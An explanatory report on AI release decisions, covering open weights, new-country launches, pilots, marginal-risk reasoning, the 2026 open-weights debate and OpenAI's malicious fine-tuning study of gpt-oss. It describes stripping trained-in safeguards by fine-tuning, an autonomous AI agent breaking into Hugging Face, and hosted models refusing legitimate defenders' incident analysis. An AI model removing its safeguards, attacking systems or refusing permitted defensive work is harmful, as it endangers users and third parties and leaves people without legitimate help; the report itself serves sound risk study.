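# Release decisions for AI models: publishing weights, entering new countries and ending pilots

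## What changes when the same model is released in a new way

A release decision is a developer's choice about who may use an AI model, where, and on whose computers. Developers usually make several for one model. A company might first let its own staff use it, then a few dozen customers, then anyone with an account in the countries it serves, and later post the model online for download. The risk can change a good deal even if the model stays the same, because each step brings in different people and leaves the developer with different means of stopping misuse. Three such steps are publishing a model's weights, opening the model in a new country, and moving it from a pilot to general release.

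### Weights, hosting and safeguards

The models discussed here are large neural networks like those behind ChatGPT. A developer trains one by feeding it enormous amounts of text or other data and repeatedly adjusting the model weights, the numbers that set how strongly its parts influence one another. The weights hold what the model has learned, and anyone who has the file can run the model, which means giving it an input and letting it compute an output. Someone who downloads finished weights avoids the cost of developing a leading system from scratch, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) put at hundreds of millions of dollars in the *International AI Safety Report*.

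People who download a model's weights still need hardware that can run it. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, needs at least 217 gigabytes to run, far more than an ordinary laptop has, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Hardware needs like this are one reason *Beyond Release* (2025) separates release from access: a file may be free to everyone but useful only to people with the right hardware and skills. A simple interface can also make a model, whether open-weight or closed, usable by malicious people who know little about computers.

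Most commercial models stay on the developer's servers. Customers send requests through an application programming interface (API) and get answers back without access to the weights. Chatbot apps work in much the same way, but through a web page. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, whether or not the developer also shares its training data and code. People often call such models "open source", but as *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains, that term traditionally means that the data and code are shared too, and nobody can rebuild a model from its weights alone. People with the weights can still adapt the model to medical notes, or to a language its developers neglected, by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples.

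Developers also use fine-tuning to make a model safer. They train it on examples, or reward and penalise its answers, until it declines requests such as help with a phishing campaign. These safeguards are part of the model's weights. Other safeguards run separately on the host's servers. Filters check requests before they reach the model and answers before they reach the user, while staff and software watch for patterns of abuse, limit how much a customer can send, and close accounts.

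Someone who downloads a model's weights gets the safeguards trained into it, but not those that run on the developer's server. They can then remove the trained-in safeguards by fine-tuning, and may do so without meaning to. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a guide by the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.ai, note that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data can weaken a model's refusals. Some developers also sell fine-tuning of hosted models through their APIs, and the guide warns that customers can use it to override those models' guardrails.

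### Release modes and what the developer can still do

Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) arranged the options in six levels from fully closed to fully open, and Bengio and colleagues use seven. Five modes are enough for questions of control. Pilots and restricted access differ mainly in purpose. A pilot is a deployment limited in users, place or time and meant to inform a decision on wider release. Restricted access, which some developers call trusted access, is for users the developer has vetted and can go on indefinitely.

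| Release mode | Who can use the model | Can the developer see use? | Ban a user? | Repair a fault? | Withdraw the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's own staff | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot | A limited group, often for a limited time | Yes, often closely | Yes | Yes, for all users at once | Yes |
| Restricted access | Vetted users | Yes | Yes, and it knows who they are | Yes, for all users at once | Yes |
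| General API access | Any customer in the countries served | Yes, but it may not know the final use | Yes | Yes, for all users at once | Yes |
| Published weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | No, apart from indirect signs | No | Only for those who choose to update | No |

A "yes" in the table means that a developer has a power, regardless of how well it uses it. Tse and colleagues concede that even API providers have a limited view of downstream use, where a customer may have built the model into a product for people the developer has no contact with. Some arrangements fall between the last two rows. For example, a developer can let approved users download the weights, so it knows who received a copy but can't see what they do with it.

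### Three events

Publishing weights changes nearly all the conditions of a model's use at once. Anyone with suitable hardware can now use the model and alter it, in any language and under any legal system. Tse and colleagues sort potential misusers by their means, from ordinary users who rely on ready-made tricks, through skilled developers and professional teams, to actors with resources comparable to a developer's. In their account, it matters most that one group can pass its work to another. A professional team can strip out the safeguards and post the result, which an ordinary user then only needs to download.

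Market expansion means offering a deployed model in a country or language community that it did not serve before. The developer keeps its servers, and with them every control in the API row. But new users write in a language that the filters and the staff who review abuse may handle less well, and different laws govern what the developer may collect or must block. There can be many new users. Bengio and colleagues report that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, while the share is probably still below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Tse and colleagues add that how much capability a society can safely absorb is affected by its ability to withstand harm, which includes things like digital literacy, cyber defence and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. They make this point about open weights, but it also applies to a launch in a new country.

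Ending a pilot changes how many people use the model and, more importantly, how they became users, while the country and the servers stay the same. OpenAI (2020) began its first API, which gave access to the language model GPT-3, with a private beta. Customers had to pass a review before their applications went live, with questions about who the end users would be and how freely they could generate text. By the time of OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), the company had dropped the waitlist, and individuals in supported countries could sign up directly. In a pilot, the developer picked the users, or they were keen enough to apply. General release also admits people whom a careful selection would have kept out, and staff who could once look at each use by hand now depend far more on automated detection.

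### Why equal capability does not mean equal risk

Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm. For a release, one has to add this up over everyone whose use of the model could hurt themselves or others:

risk = Σ (pᵢ × sᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the chance that person *i*'s use leads to harm within, say, a year, and sᵢ is the total harm to all victims if it does. Testing the model's capability helps estimate both quantities but isn't enough to determine either.

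As an invented example, suppose a pilot has 1,000 vetted users, each with a one-in-100,000 chance per year of causing $1 million of damage. The expected damage is $10,000 a year. If the developer opens the model to 10 million customers who are each just as likely to cause damage, the figure rises to $100 million. Suppose instead that the developer publishes the weights, and only 100,000 people have the machines to run them. Without filters or bans, the chance per person might rise to one in 1,000. The expected damage would again be $100 million a year, with a hundredth as many users. The damage per attack can also change, because a host that notices an attack can stop it partway, while nobody can do that to a copy on a private machine.

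Real estimates are much less neat than this. The probability of a rare disaster is mostly guesswork, and a sum like this treats a thousand small frauds and one large catastrophe as equal if their total harm is the same. It also leaves out the benefits of a release and counts harm that people could have done anyway with other tools. The marginal risk of a release is the risk it adds to what existing tools and models already make possible.

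Tse and colleagues conclude from the same reasoning that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one. This rule holds if losing the host's safeguards raises the chance of harm, which depends on how much misuse the safeguards were preventing and whether the people they stopped could have used another model.

### Why published weights stay published

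A developer can restrict access to a model by shutting down an API, leaving a country or returning the model to a pilot, though it may lose money and customers. It cannot recall published weights. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can remove their copies, which according to Bengio and colleagues is a real barrier for many casual misusers, but determined people will have kept a copy or will find one elsewhere. The developer can also post a corrected version, but anyone who prefers the faulty one can keep using it.

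Licences offer limited protection against misuse of published weights. Özcan and colleagues cite the reported use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence terms explicitly prohibited. A developer cannot take back weights it has published, but it can keep them private now and publish them later. The drawback of waiting is that researchers and smaller companies go without the model in the meantime.

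Other kinds of release can also have lasting effects. Closing an account does not return the money its owner stole, and a competitor can copy some of a hosted model's abilities by training its own model on the hosted model's answers, a technique called distillation. But in those cases the developer can still stop supplying the model. Weights can also leak before the developer releases them. In 2022 Stability AI launched its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, intending to release the weights later. According to Solaiman, the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted launch.

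### GPT-2 and after

In 2019, OpenAI finished GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any opening in fairly fluent prose. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced that OpenAI would withhold the full version, with 1.5 billion weights, and publish only a much smaller one. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. It also admitted that some researchers could reproduce the work, and called the decision an experiment. In May it published a larger version and adopted "staged release", the "gradual release of a family of models over time". It released another in August and the full model in November, while outside partners studied the unreleased versions.

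The partners' results were mixed. A Cornell team asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10, and the full model scored 6.91, compared with 6.72 for the next size down. The small gap made OpenAI more inclined to publish the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four different ideologies. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, but the company had estimated in August that a working system would probably need at least 99.9% accuracy. OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence" of actual misuse.

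That last finding is weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI had no record of what people did with the smaller versions once they were out, and it acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. If a stage had gone badly, OpenAI could have cancelled the next one but could not have taken back what it had already released. By August, it had also spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes how Connor Leahy, an independent researcher, announced that he would publish his own copy in defiance of the policy. Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) put the cost of training a model of that class from scratch at around $20.

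With GPT-3, in 2020, OpenAI stopped publishing the weights of its main language models and sold access through an API instead. Its reasons were partly commercial, but it also argued that few organisations could afford to run so large a model and that access was safer if it could be adjusted later. The API let OpenAI see more of how the model was used. By 2022 it had stopped hundreds of actors from misusing GPT-3, many of them for purposes it had not prepared for, such as spam for dubious medical products. It had also capped the length of outputs to hinder propaganda, then found in a pilot that the caps made little difference to violations of its rules. In a submission to a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) said it had worked with Microsoft to disrupt state-linked hackers who were using its models, which would have been impossible if the hackers had held the weights. OpenAI has an interest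 in this argument because it sells hosted access, but it is clear that a developer can't cut off someone who runs a model from their own copy of the weights.

After GPT-2, OpenAI did not publish the weights of another language model until August 2025. By then, staged release meant gradually giving more users access to one model, rather than publishing a series of larger models as OpenAI had planned with GPT-2. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models that are most capable of security exploits, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 while it held back the weights for two weeks, Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

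## Arguments about how much risk a release adds

Estimating the marginal risk of a release requires comparing its results with what would have happened without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out how to make that comparison for the deliberate misuse of open-weight models.

### Marginal risk as a difference between two worlds

Picture two versions of the next year that start out identical, except that in one of them the developer publishes a model's weights. The marginal risk is the difference in expected harm between them:

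marginal risk = R(with release) − R(without release)

Attackers who lack a new model still have search engines, older software and other companies' models. If the model is released, defenders can use it too, and they can adjust to the new attacks. Releasing a very capable model can therefore add almost no risk, or even reduce risk if it helps defenders more than attackers.

Kapoor and colleagues based their steps on threat modelling, the computer security practice of working out who might attack a system and how. They applied the steps to two kinds of misuse.

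| Step | Automated search for software flaws | Fake sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| Threat: who would do what, and with what means? | Lone hackers, small groups or state-backed teams look for flaws to exploit | Individuals or online groups make images of people they know or of public figures |
| Existing risk, without open models | Attackers already have automated tools and need only one flaw that works | People have long used Photoshop and face-swapping tools; one Telegram bot made over 100,000 images of women |
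| Existing defences | Layered security, rewards for reporting flaws, and defenders' use of the same tools | Platforms take down known images, but the software runs on ordinary devices |
| Added risk | No known case of an attacker succeeding with an open model | Open models let non-experts make images of a chosen person, and there are already victims |
| Ease of defence against the added risk | Defenders can use models to find and patch flaws first | Nobody can recall the models, though platforms can remove the images and the versions tuned to make them |

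A final step is to state the uncertainties and assumptions. For software flaws, for example, Kapoor and colleagues assume that defenders will keep better access to the best tools than attackers have. In February 2024, they judged the marginal risk to be low for software flaws and considerable for sexual images. Open-weight models have since become far better at finding and exploiting flaws, so the judgment about software flaws may no longer hold, even if the steps are still the right ones.

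How much risk a release adds also depends on the baseline. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one kind of attack would succeed 100 times a year if a developer kept its model private, 130 times if it sold API access, and 150 times if it published the weights. Publishing adds 50 successful attacks compared with keeping the model private but only 20 compared with selling access. A developer that already sells access and is deciding whether to publish should use the 20. To estimate that difference, the developer has to know how well its API safeguards work, and Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is safe.

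When Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the steps in their method, they found six incomplete. Some researchers, for example, had shown that an open model could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but not how much of it was already on the web. The incomplete studies therefore could not show how much open models increased the risk, though the risk may not be small. Kapoor and colleagues also say their method is not a complete guide to release decisions, because it leaves out the benefits of a release, the downsides of withholding one, and dangers nobody has thought of yet.

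### When small increases add up

Once a model is public, it becomes part of the existing technology against which people judge the next one. If R₀ is the expected yearly harm before any release and Rₙ the harm after *n* releases, the marginal risks add up to the whole change:

(R₁ − R₀) + (R₂ − R₁) + … + (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) = Rₙ − R₀

Suppose a reviewer approves any release that raises expected harm by less than 3%, and each release raises it by 2%. Every release passes, but after 20 of them expected harm is 49% higher than at the start. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario. It proposes deciding in advance how much total risk is tolerable and comparing each increase with that fixed limit. Tse and colleagues likewise want developers to review from time to time whether the accumulated trend should change the threshold for release.

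The reply is that if banks, hospitals and software companies improve their defences between releases, the total risk can stay level or fall while models become more capable. The report makes this point itself, but nothing guarantees that defences will keep up, so the total still needs to be measured. A harder problem is that a fixed limit on the total does not determine which developer should stop. A company that holds back a model adding 2% leaves the total where it was, and a competitor may publish a similar model a month later. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to open. A limit on total risk therefore needs someone with authority over more than one developer.

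### Four dimensions of a risk threshold

Tse and colleagues instead approach the limit by asking how much danger a society can absorb. They use four dimensions: deployment environment (E), threat source (T), enabling capability (C) and societal resilience (R, not the expected harm above). The table applies them to two of the release decisions in this report.

| Dimension | What it covers | Publishing the weights | Taking a closed model into a new country |
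|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | Where people use the model, for what, and under which rules and oversight | Any setting and legal system, with no oversight by the developer | The same servers, but new laws, languages and uses |
| Threat source | People, errors and faults that could set off harm | Anyone who can run or alter the model, plus faults that fine-tuning introduces | New users, some of them criminals, whom the developer can still ban |
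| Enabling capability | The abilities that make a given harm possible | The most that a well-resourced group could get from the model by training it further | Much the same, though skill in the local language now matters |
| Societal resilience | The ability to withstand harm and recover from it | That of every society the copies reach, with defenders also free to use them | That of the new country when the service opens |

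Tse and colleagues say that a model crosses the threshold when E, T and C together exceed what R can absorb. They want reviewers to judge all four together and don't give a formula.

Publishing weights worsens the first three at once, which is why the threshold has to sit at a lower level of capability. For example, a hosted model might become unacceptable at 70 on a scale of dangerous capability. A new model scores 60 with its safeguards in place, so the developer can host it. If the developer publishes the weights, a professional team might raise the score to 68 by further training. And without filters or bans, society might tolerate only 65. The same model is then safe enough to host but not to publish.

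Tse and colleagues think the threshold could rise over time if the community around open models gets good at finding threats, and that open weights can strengthen resilience by letting defenders build their own tools. They also accept that a model adds little risk if it only repeats what is already cheap and easy to get. This leaves much to judgement, since two reviewers could agree about all four dimensions and still disagree about whether the first three outpace the last.

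The same reasoning applies when a closed model enters a new country, even though the developer keeps control. Suppose people in the country have learned to recognise foreign scams by their clumsy grammar. A model that writes the language well removes that warning sign, and the country's banks may have no quick way to stop a suspicious payment. The model could cross the threshold there after years of acceptable use elsewhere. The developer would again have to ask what people already have, because the launch adds less risk if local criminals can run an open-weight model that writes the language just as well. The developer can also open the service with tighter limits and relax them later, or withdraw if the launch goes badly.

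### Publish now or wait a month

A developer that wants to publish can offer the model through its API first. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes this sequence: the developer uses the hosted period to look for dangerous features, and releases the weights if it is confident that they pose minimal systemic risk. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, opened hosted access to its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights 11 days later, according to Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*

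Whether to wait depends on the few quantities below. Their values are invented, and the last column shows how much each would have to change, with the others fixed, to reverse the answer.

| Input | Value | Publishing now is better if it is |
|---|---|---|
| *p*: chance that the model has a serious flaw nobody has found | 5% | below 3.4% |
| *d*: chance that a month of API use reveals the flaw, if there is one | 60% | below 41% |
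| *L*: added harm if weights with the flaw become public | $500 million | below $342 million |
| *B*: benefit lost by publishing a month later | $10 million | above $14.75 million |
| *h*: harm from the flaw during the month on the API | $5 million | above $100 million |

Assume that the developer can quickly repair a flaw it finds and then publish the corrected model. Waiting prevents the large harm only if the flaw exists and the month reveals it, which has a probability of *p* × *d*, or 3%. The cost of waiting is the lost benefit plus whatever harm a flaw does in the meantime:

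advantage of waiting = *p* × *d* × *L* − *B* − *p* × *h* = $15 million − $10 million − $0.25 million = $4.75 million

On these numbers, the developer should wait. If attackers could already do half the damage with a comparable model published by a rival, *L* would fall to $250 million and publishing now would be better by $2.75 million. Publishing now would also be better if security teams urgently needed the weights and each month of delay cost $20 million.

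The case for waiting depends on nobody being able to recall published weights. If the developer could withdraw them as easily as it can shut down an API, and a month of public weights did no more harm than a month of API access, it could publish now, collect the $10 million and withdraw them if the flaw appeared.

Waiting also becomes less useful as time passes. If no flaw turns up during the month, the chance that there is one falls from 5% to about 2.1%. A second month, with the same 60% chance of revealing a flaw if there is one, would then produce a net loss of about $3.9 million, so the developer should publish.

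Two of the inputs are especially hard to estimate. A flaw that is ten times rarer but ten times as harmful gives almost the same result, and nobody can tell a 0.5% chance from a 0.05% one by looking at a model that has never caused a disaster. The value of *d* may also be lower than it looks. API customers use the model with its safeguards on, but the flaw that matters after publication may appear only once someone has trained those safeguards away. A month without incidents on the API is therefore weak evidence about that flaw, unless the developer uses the month to run a malicious fine-tuning test, in which its own staff train the model towards harmful ability to see how bad the result could be.

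### The industry letter of July 2026

In July 2026, some US officials were reportedly considering a ban on the use of Chinese open-weight models by American companies. Twenty-five companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and Hugging Face, replied on 24 July with an open letter, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories on 2 August, with OpenAI among the later ones. Microsoft's copy of the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists more than 270 as of 3 August, including Google and SpaceX.

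The signatories argue on economic grounds that open weights let a hospital or small manufacturer build on an advanced model without training one or paying the highest prices for every task. Customers can keep their data on their own machines and avoid dependence on one supplier, and developers have to compete. A marginal-risk calculation leaves out these benefits, though their size is less clear. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* lists the effect of open weights on competition as a key gap in the evidence, and Kapoor and colleagues doubt that open models will do much to reduce concentration in the chip market, where NVIDIA is itself a leading supplier.

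The letter concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but argues that attackers will use advanced AI in any case, so defenders need models of comparable ability. An incident that same month gives this argument some support. After an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face, the company's staff wanted to analyse more than 17,000 of the intruder's recorded actions. Commey recounts that they first tried leading models through commercial APIs, which refused because the requests contained real attack commands. The staff finished the work on their own machines with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai. Brookings, a Washington think tank, cites the case in arguing for open weights.

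The incident shows that a host's safeguards can hinder defenders. It is weaker evidence for publishing weights to everyone, since Commey points out that emergency responders could instead keep a vetted model on their own servers or get special permission from an API provider. No one has measured how often such refusals happen, either.

The signatories also argue that relying on a few closed vendors is itself dangerous, because those vendors can be breached or fail in ways that outsiders can't detect, and one fault can then affect every customer. Kapoor and colleagues make a similar point about many applications depending on the same model. Open weights do not automatically solve this. Tse and colleagues note that if most companies build on the same few open models, they share those models' flaws too. Openness helps most here if it leads to a real variety of models.

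### Zuckerberg and the balance of power

In Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone*, published on 10 August 2026, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg argues that safety with superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability, comes from spreading power rather than from perfecting one system. He suggests that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are now. Similarly, a single owner of a superintelligent hacker could break into nearly anything, while wide access would let people secure all their systems. He thinks the most dangerous course would be for the leading companies to train powerful models and keep them to themselves.

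Zuckerberg expects the police, the military and other defenders to have more computing power than attackers, and so to get more out of the same models, and sometimes to have better models too. He proposes that developers give the government unfinished versions of new models during training, so that it can repair critical systems before the public gets access. He opposes limits on foreign open models and warns that the United States could lose its lead if American releases are delayed by even a month. In the calculation above, that amounts to a very large *B*. He allows that more time could be worthwhile when American companies are well ahead.

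The lawyer example works because both sides of a lawsuit use the same kind of tool against each other. Software security is partly similar, since a defender can find the same flaw as an attacker and patch it. Biology may be different, and Zuckerberg calls for "additional humility" there because history offers little guide to how likely an attack is. He would concentrate on controlling dangerous materials and speeding up the approval of treatments, and would change course if harmful cases began to appear. Changing course would be less effective for published weights, because people would already have copies.

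Meta also has a commercial reason to take this position. It released a family of small open models on the day the essay came out, and Nolan (2026), in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*, suggests that the company may be trying to regain momentum after falling short of OpenAI and Anthropic. Some critics object that distributing superintelligence more fairly does not help if it is too dangerous for anyone to build. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, told Fortune (2026) that governments should arrange a pause in advanced AI development.

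### Amodei and mandatory tests

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered the industry letter on 27 July in a statement on the company's website. Anthropic had not signed the letter, and some people had accused it of wanting a ban on open weights to protect its business. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated such a ban. He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and thinks that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because terrorists and hackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

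He instead wants mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks (alignment risk is the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend). Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. The tests would have to be global to work, and he thinks China might agree to limited cooperation because it also has an interest in preventing biological attacks.

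Amodei accepts much of the letter's economic case but rejects the assumption that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials. Developing, making and distributing a vaccine would take years even if all went well. Even if both sides had the same model, the attacker would be far ahead, because the defender's slowest steps happen in factories and clinics. If he is right, lessons about attack and defence in cyber security apply poorly to biology.

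Mandatory tests would apply equally to open and closed developers, which partly answers the suspicion that Anthropic, a seller of closed models, is protecting its own business. Open developers might still find the tests harder to pass, because testers would have to consider altered versions of their models. Tests also can't settle everything Amodei wants them to. They can show whether a model gives useful help with a weapon, but not how many people would try to build one or how fast a country could respond.

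### Holding open models behind the frontier

One compromise between publishing everything and publishing nothing is to let open models trail the most capable closed ones. In *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Ben Brooks described this approach as an emerging consensus and opposed it. OpenAI had just published an open model weaker than its best closed one, Meta had delayed its largest model, and some researchers were calling for "precautionary friction", an enforced gap between closed and open releases.

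The best argument for a gap is that it gives society time to adapt. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls the period between the first demonstration of a dangerous ability and its spread an "adaptation buffer". During that time, vetted defenders can find flaws and distribute patches. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, also describes a six-month lag as a window for defenders. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the blogger Scott Alexander extends the argument to AI systems that might act against people. If the closed models were under control and the open ones were not, people would have about six months to prepare with the closed models' help. Alexander does not want a ban, however, and expects the gap to persist without one.

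A head start is only useful if defenders finish their work in time. Commey gives a formula for the chance that they do:

P = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the rate at which defenders put protection in place, λ is the rate at which attackers find another model that is good enough, and τ is the length of the head start in years. If defenders need two years on average and attackers need three months, a year's head start succeeds only 11% of the time, and a longer one would hardly help. If defenders need about five months and attackers need just over a year, a six-month head start succeeds about 60% of the time. The length of a head start is therefore a poor measure of its value on its own. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) makes the related point that when attackers and defenders draw on the same model, the defenders' lead depends on how the developer times its release.

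Lawfare accepts that buffers also delay a model's benefits. CEPS questions who counts as a defender, since a large bank may get early access while the volunteer who maintains widely used software does not. Brooks worries most about what he calls "digital feudalism", an economy in which everyone has to rent essential AI from a few companies. He wants governments to permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only if there is confident evidence of an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. He would accept mandatory outside evaluation before release. Özcan and colleagues would instead put the burden of proof on the developer and open a model's weights only with credible evidence that the risks can be effectively reduced.

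In August 2025, Brooks judged that even the best models gave bad actors only a negligible advantage. That premise is much harder to defend after AI agents broke into a real company in July 2026. His objection to dependence on a few suppliers does not rely on that premise.

### Open weights and safety research

Researchers who study how a model works internally need its weights, because an API returns only answers. With the weights, they can trace which parts of the network produce a behaviour, change those parts and observe the effect. They can also repeat an experiment years later, whereas a company may retire a hosted model in the middle of a study. Kapoor and colleagues add that closed models' filters can make some research impossible, such as simulating how people behave online, including abusive behaviour. According to Tse and colleagues, open weights also let testers imitate attackers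 more realistically, since both have the same tools.

Someone who thinks the greatest danger is losing control of much more powerful systems later may have reason to publish a model even if some people misuse it now, because research on today's models might prevent a far larger harm. This argument holds only if publishing leads to a good deal of research that would not otherwise happen, and if that research makes models safer faster than it makes them more capable. The signatories of the industry letter expect outside researchers to find weaknesses and develop safeguards. Amodei thinks the opposite effect is at least as likely, because safeguards are hard to maintain on an open model.

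Instead of publishing a model's weights, a developer could let vetted researchers examine them privately. This would provide many of the same benefits, and researchers could study the most capable models rather than those that are already public. But the developer would decide who got access and could refuse likely critics.

### The facts in dispute

Commey built a mathematical model to show how these disagreements affect the choice. It is based on the fact that withholding an AI model delays some people more than others. If someone would find an adequate substitute at a rate of λ per year, the chance that they still have none after *t* years is e^(−λt), so publication raises their chance of having access by that amount. With Commey's illustrative rates, well-resourced attackers take about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute, and ordinary defenders take about 1.43. After one year,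 publication has raised the attackers' chance of having such a model by 39 percentage points and the defenders' by 50. The increase is nearly 100 points for casual attackers, who would not look for a substitute.

Commey then compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing weights with safeguards came out best in 44% of them, giving defenders early access before publication in 31%, keeping access controlled in 18%, and publishing with few restrictions in 7%. These percentages are not probabilities that each policy is right. The share for controlled access rose to 32% with a wider range of assumptions and fell to 8% with a narrower one.

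The result is so sensitive because nobody has good measurements of the facts on which the two sides differ:

- How soon would capable attackers get an equally good model anyway? People who favour a gap expect a useful delay, while defenders of openness expect theft, copying or a foreign release to end it quickly.
- How many people would cause harm only if they could download a model easily? Even safeguards that an expert can remove may stop many of them.
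- Do defenders turn access into protection faster than attackers turn it into harm? Zuckerberg expects so in general, Amodei doubts it for biology, and the answer may differ from one field to another.
- How much misuse do hosted safeguards prevent, and how often do they block legitimate defenders, as they did at Hugging Face?
- How much safety research needs public weights, and how much could go ahead if developers gave outsiders private access?

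## Experiments on models whose weights have been altered

Experiments on altered models replace some of the guesswork about a release with measurements, but only for the kinds of attack the researchers try. A developer can run these experiments before publishing the weights, and outsiders can run them on any open-weight model.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

OpenAI staff ran a malicious fine-tuning test on gpt-oss, the open-weight model the company published in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) explains that earlier developers had mostly reported how often the published version of a model refused harmful requests. Refusal rates are a poor guide to what an attacker could get from the model after training it further.

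The team worked on the larger of two gpt-oss models and focused on biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI also tracks the danger of AI that improves itself, but the team judged that gpt-oss was far from a worrying level there and that a little extra training would not change this. They assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing and collect specialist data, but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch.

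The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. One round rewarded the model for complying with requests it would normally refuse. Refusals fell almost to zero, and the model kept its general abilities. Other training aimed to improve its skills in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, the model practised on specialist questions with access to a web browser. For cybersecurity, it practised on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a specially prepared system to find a hidden piece of text.

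The team then compared the altered model with o3, a closed OpenAI model. For biology, they used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to approximate what an attacker might get by tricking the public version. In biology they also compared the altered model with three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Test | Altered gpt-oss against o3 | Against the open-weight models |
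|---|---|---|
| Practical biological knowledge that is rarely written down | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Long answers on the stages of a biological attack | Lower | No clear difference |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek |
| Finding errors in unpublished protocols | Lower | Clearly higher |
| Four outside biology tests, on average | About level | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek |
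| Professional capture-the-flag challenges | Lower | Not compared |
| Break-ins to simulated networks, without hints | Both scored zero | Not compared |

The extra training helped much more in biology than in cybersecurity. Part of the gain in biology came from removing refusals, but gpt-oss had never refused the cybersecurity tasks. It failed them mostly for general reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too early. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve three-quarters of the professional set. An attacker searching public source code for flaws could make that many attempts, but hundreds of failures on a live network would be hard to hide.

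OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which its safety policy calls for stronger safeguards. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. Because the altered gpt-oss was weaker than o3 overall, the team inferred that it was below High too. They also inferred that publishing gpt-oss would add little danger, because other open-weight models scored close to it on most of the biology tests. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that the company's Safety Advisory Group agreed that the model had not reached High in either domain.

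In their 2025 abstract, Wallace and colleagues wrote only that the results "contributed to our decision to release the model". In their abstract for the ICLR machine-learning conference, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2026) wrote that the "net new harm from releasing gpt-oss is limited". The second claim is about effects in the world, so it needs more support than test scores can give.

### Does "below o3" mean "little added harm"?

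The comparison with o3 is reassuring only if a model somewhat weaker than o3 would be safe with its weights public. Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model becomes dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one. If so, it is not enough for a model to fall below a threshold that OpenAI also applies to hosted models, and how far below it falls matters too. METR (2025), an independent evaluator that reviewed the study's methods for OpenAI, pointed out that o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four earlier biology tests. The exception was the test on published protocols, so much depended on that one result. The newer test on unpublished protocols gives some further support, since o3 fell short of the experts there too.

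METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but did not share them. Outsiders therefore can't tell how far the altered gpt-oss fell below those thresholds.

The comparison with other open-weight models has a different weakness. The team did not give those models the same harmful training, so it probably underestimated what attackers could already do with them and overstated how much gpt-oss added. That error is on the cautious side. But if the existing models are already dangerous, a new model that only matches them is dangerous too. Wallace and colleagues accept this and warn that small increases in capability could add up to the High level.

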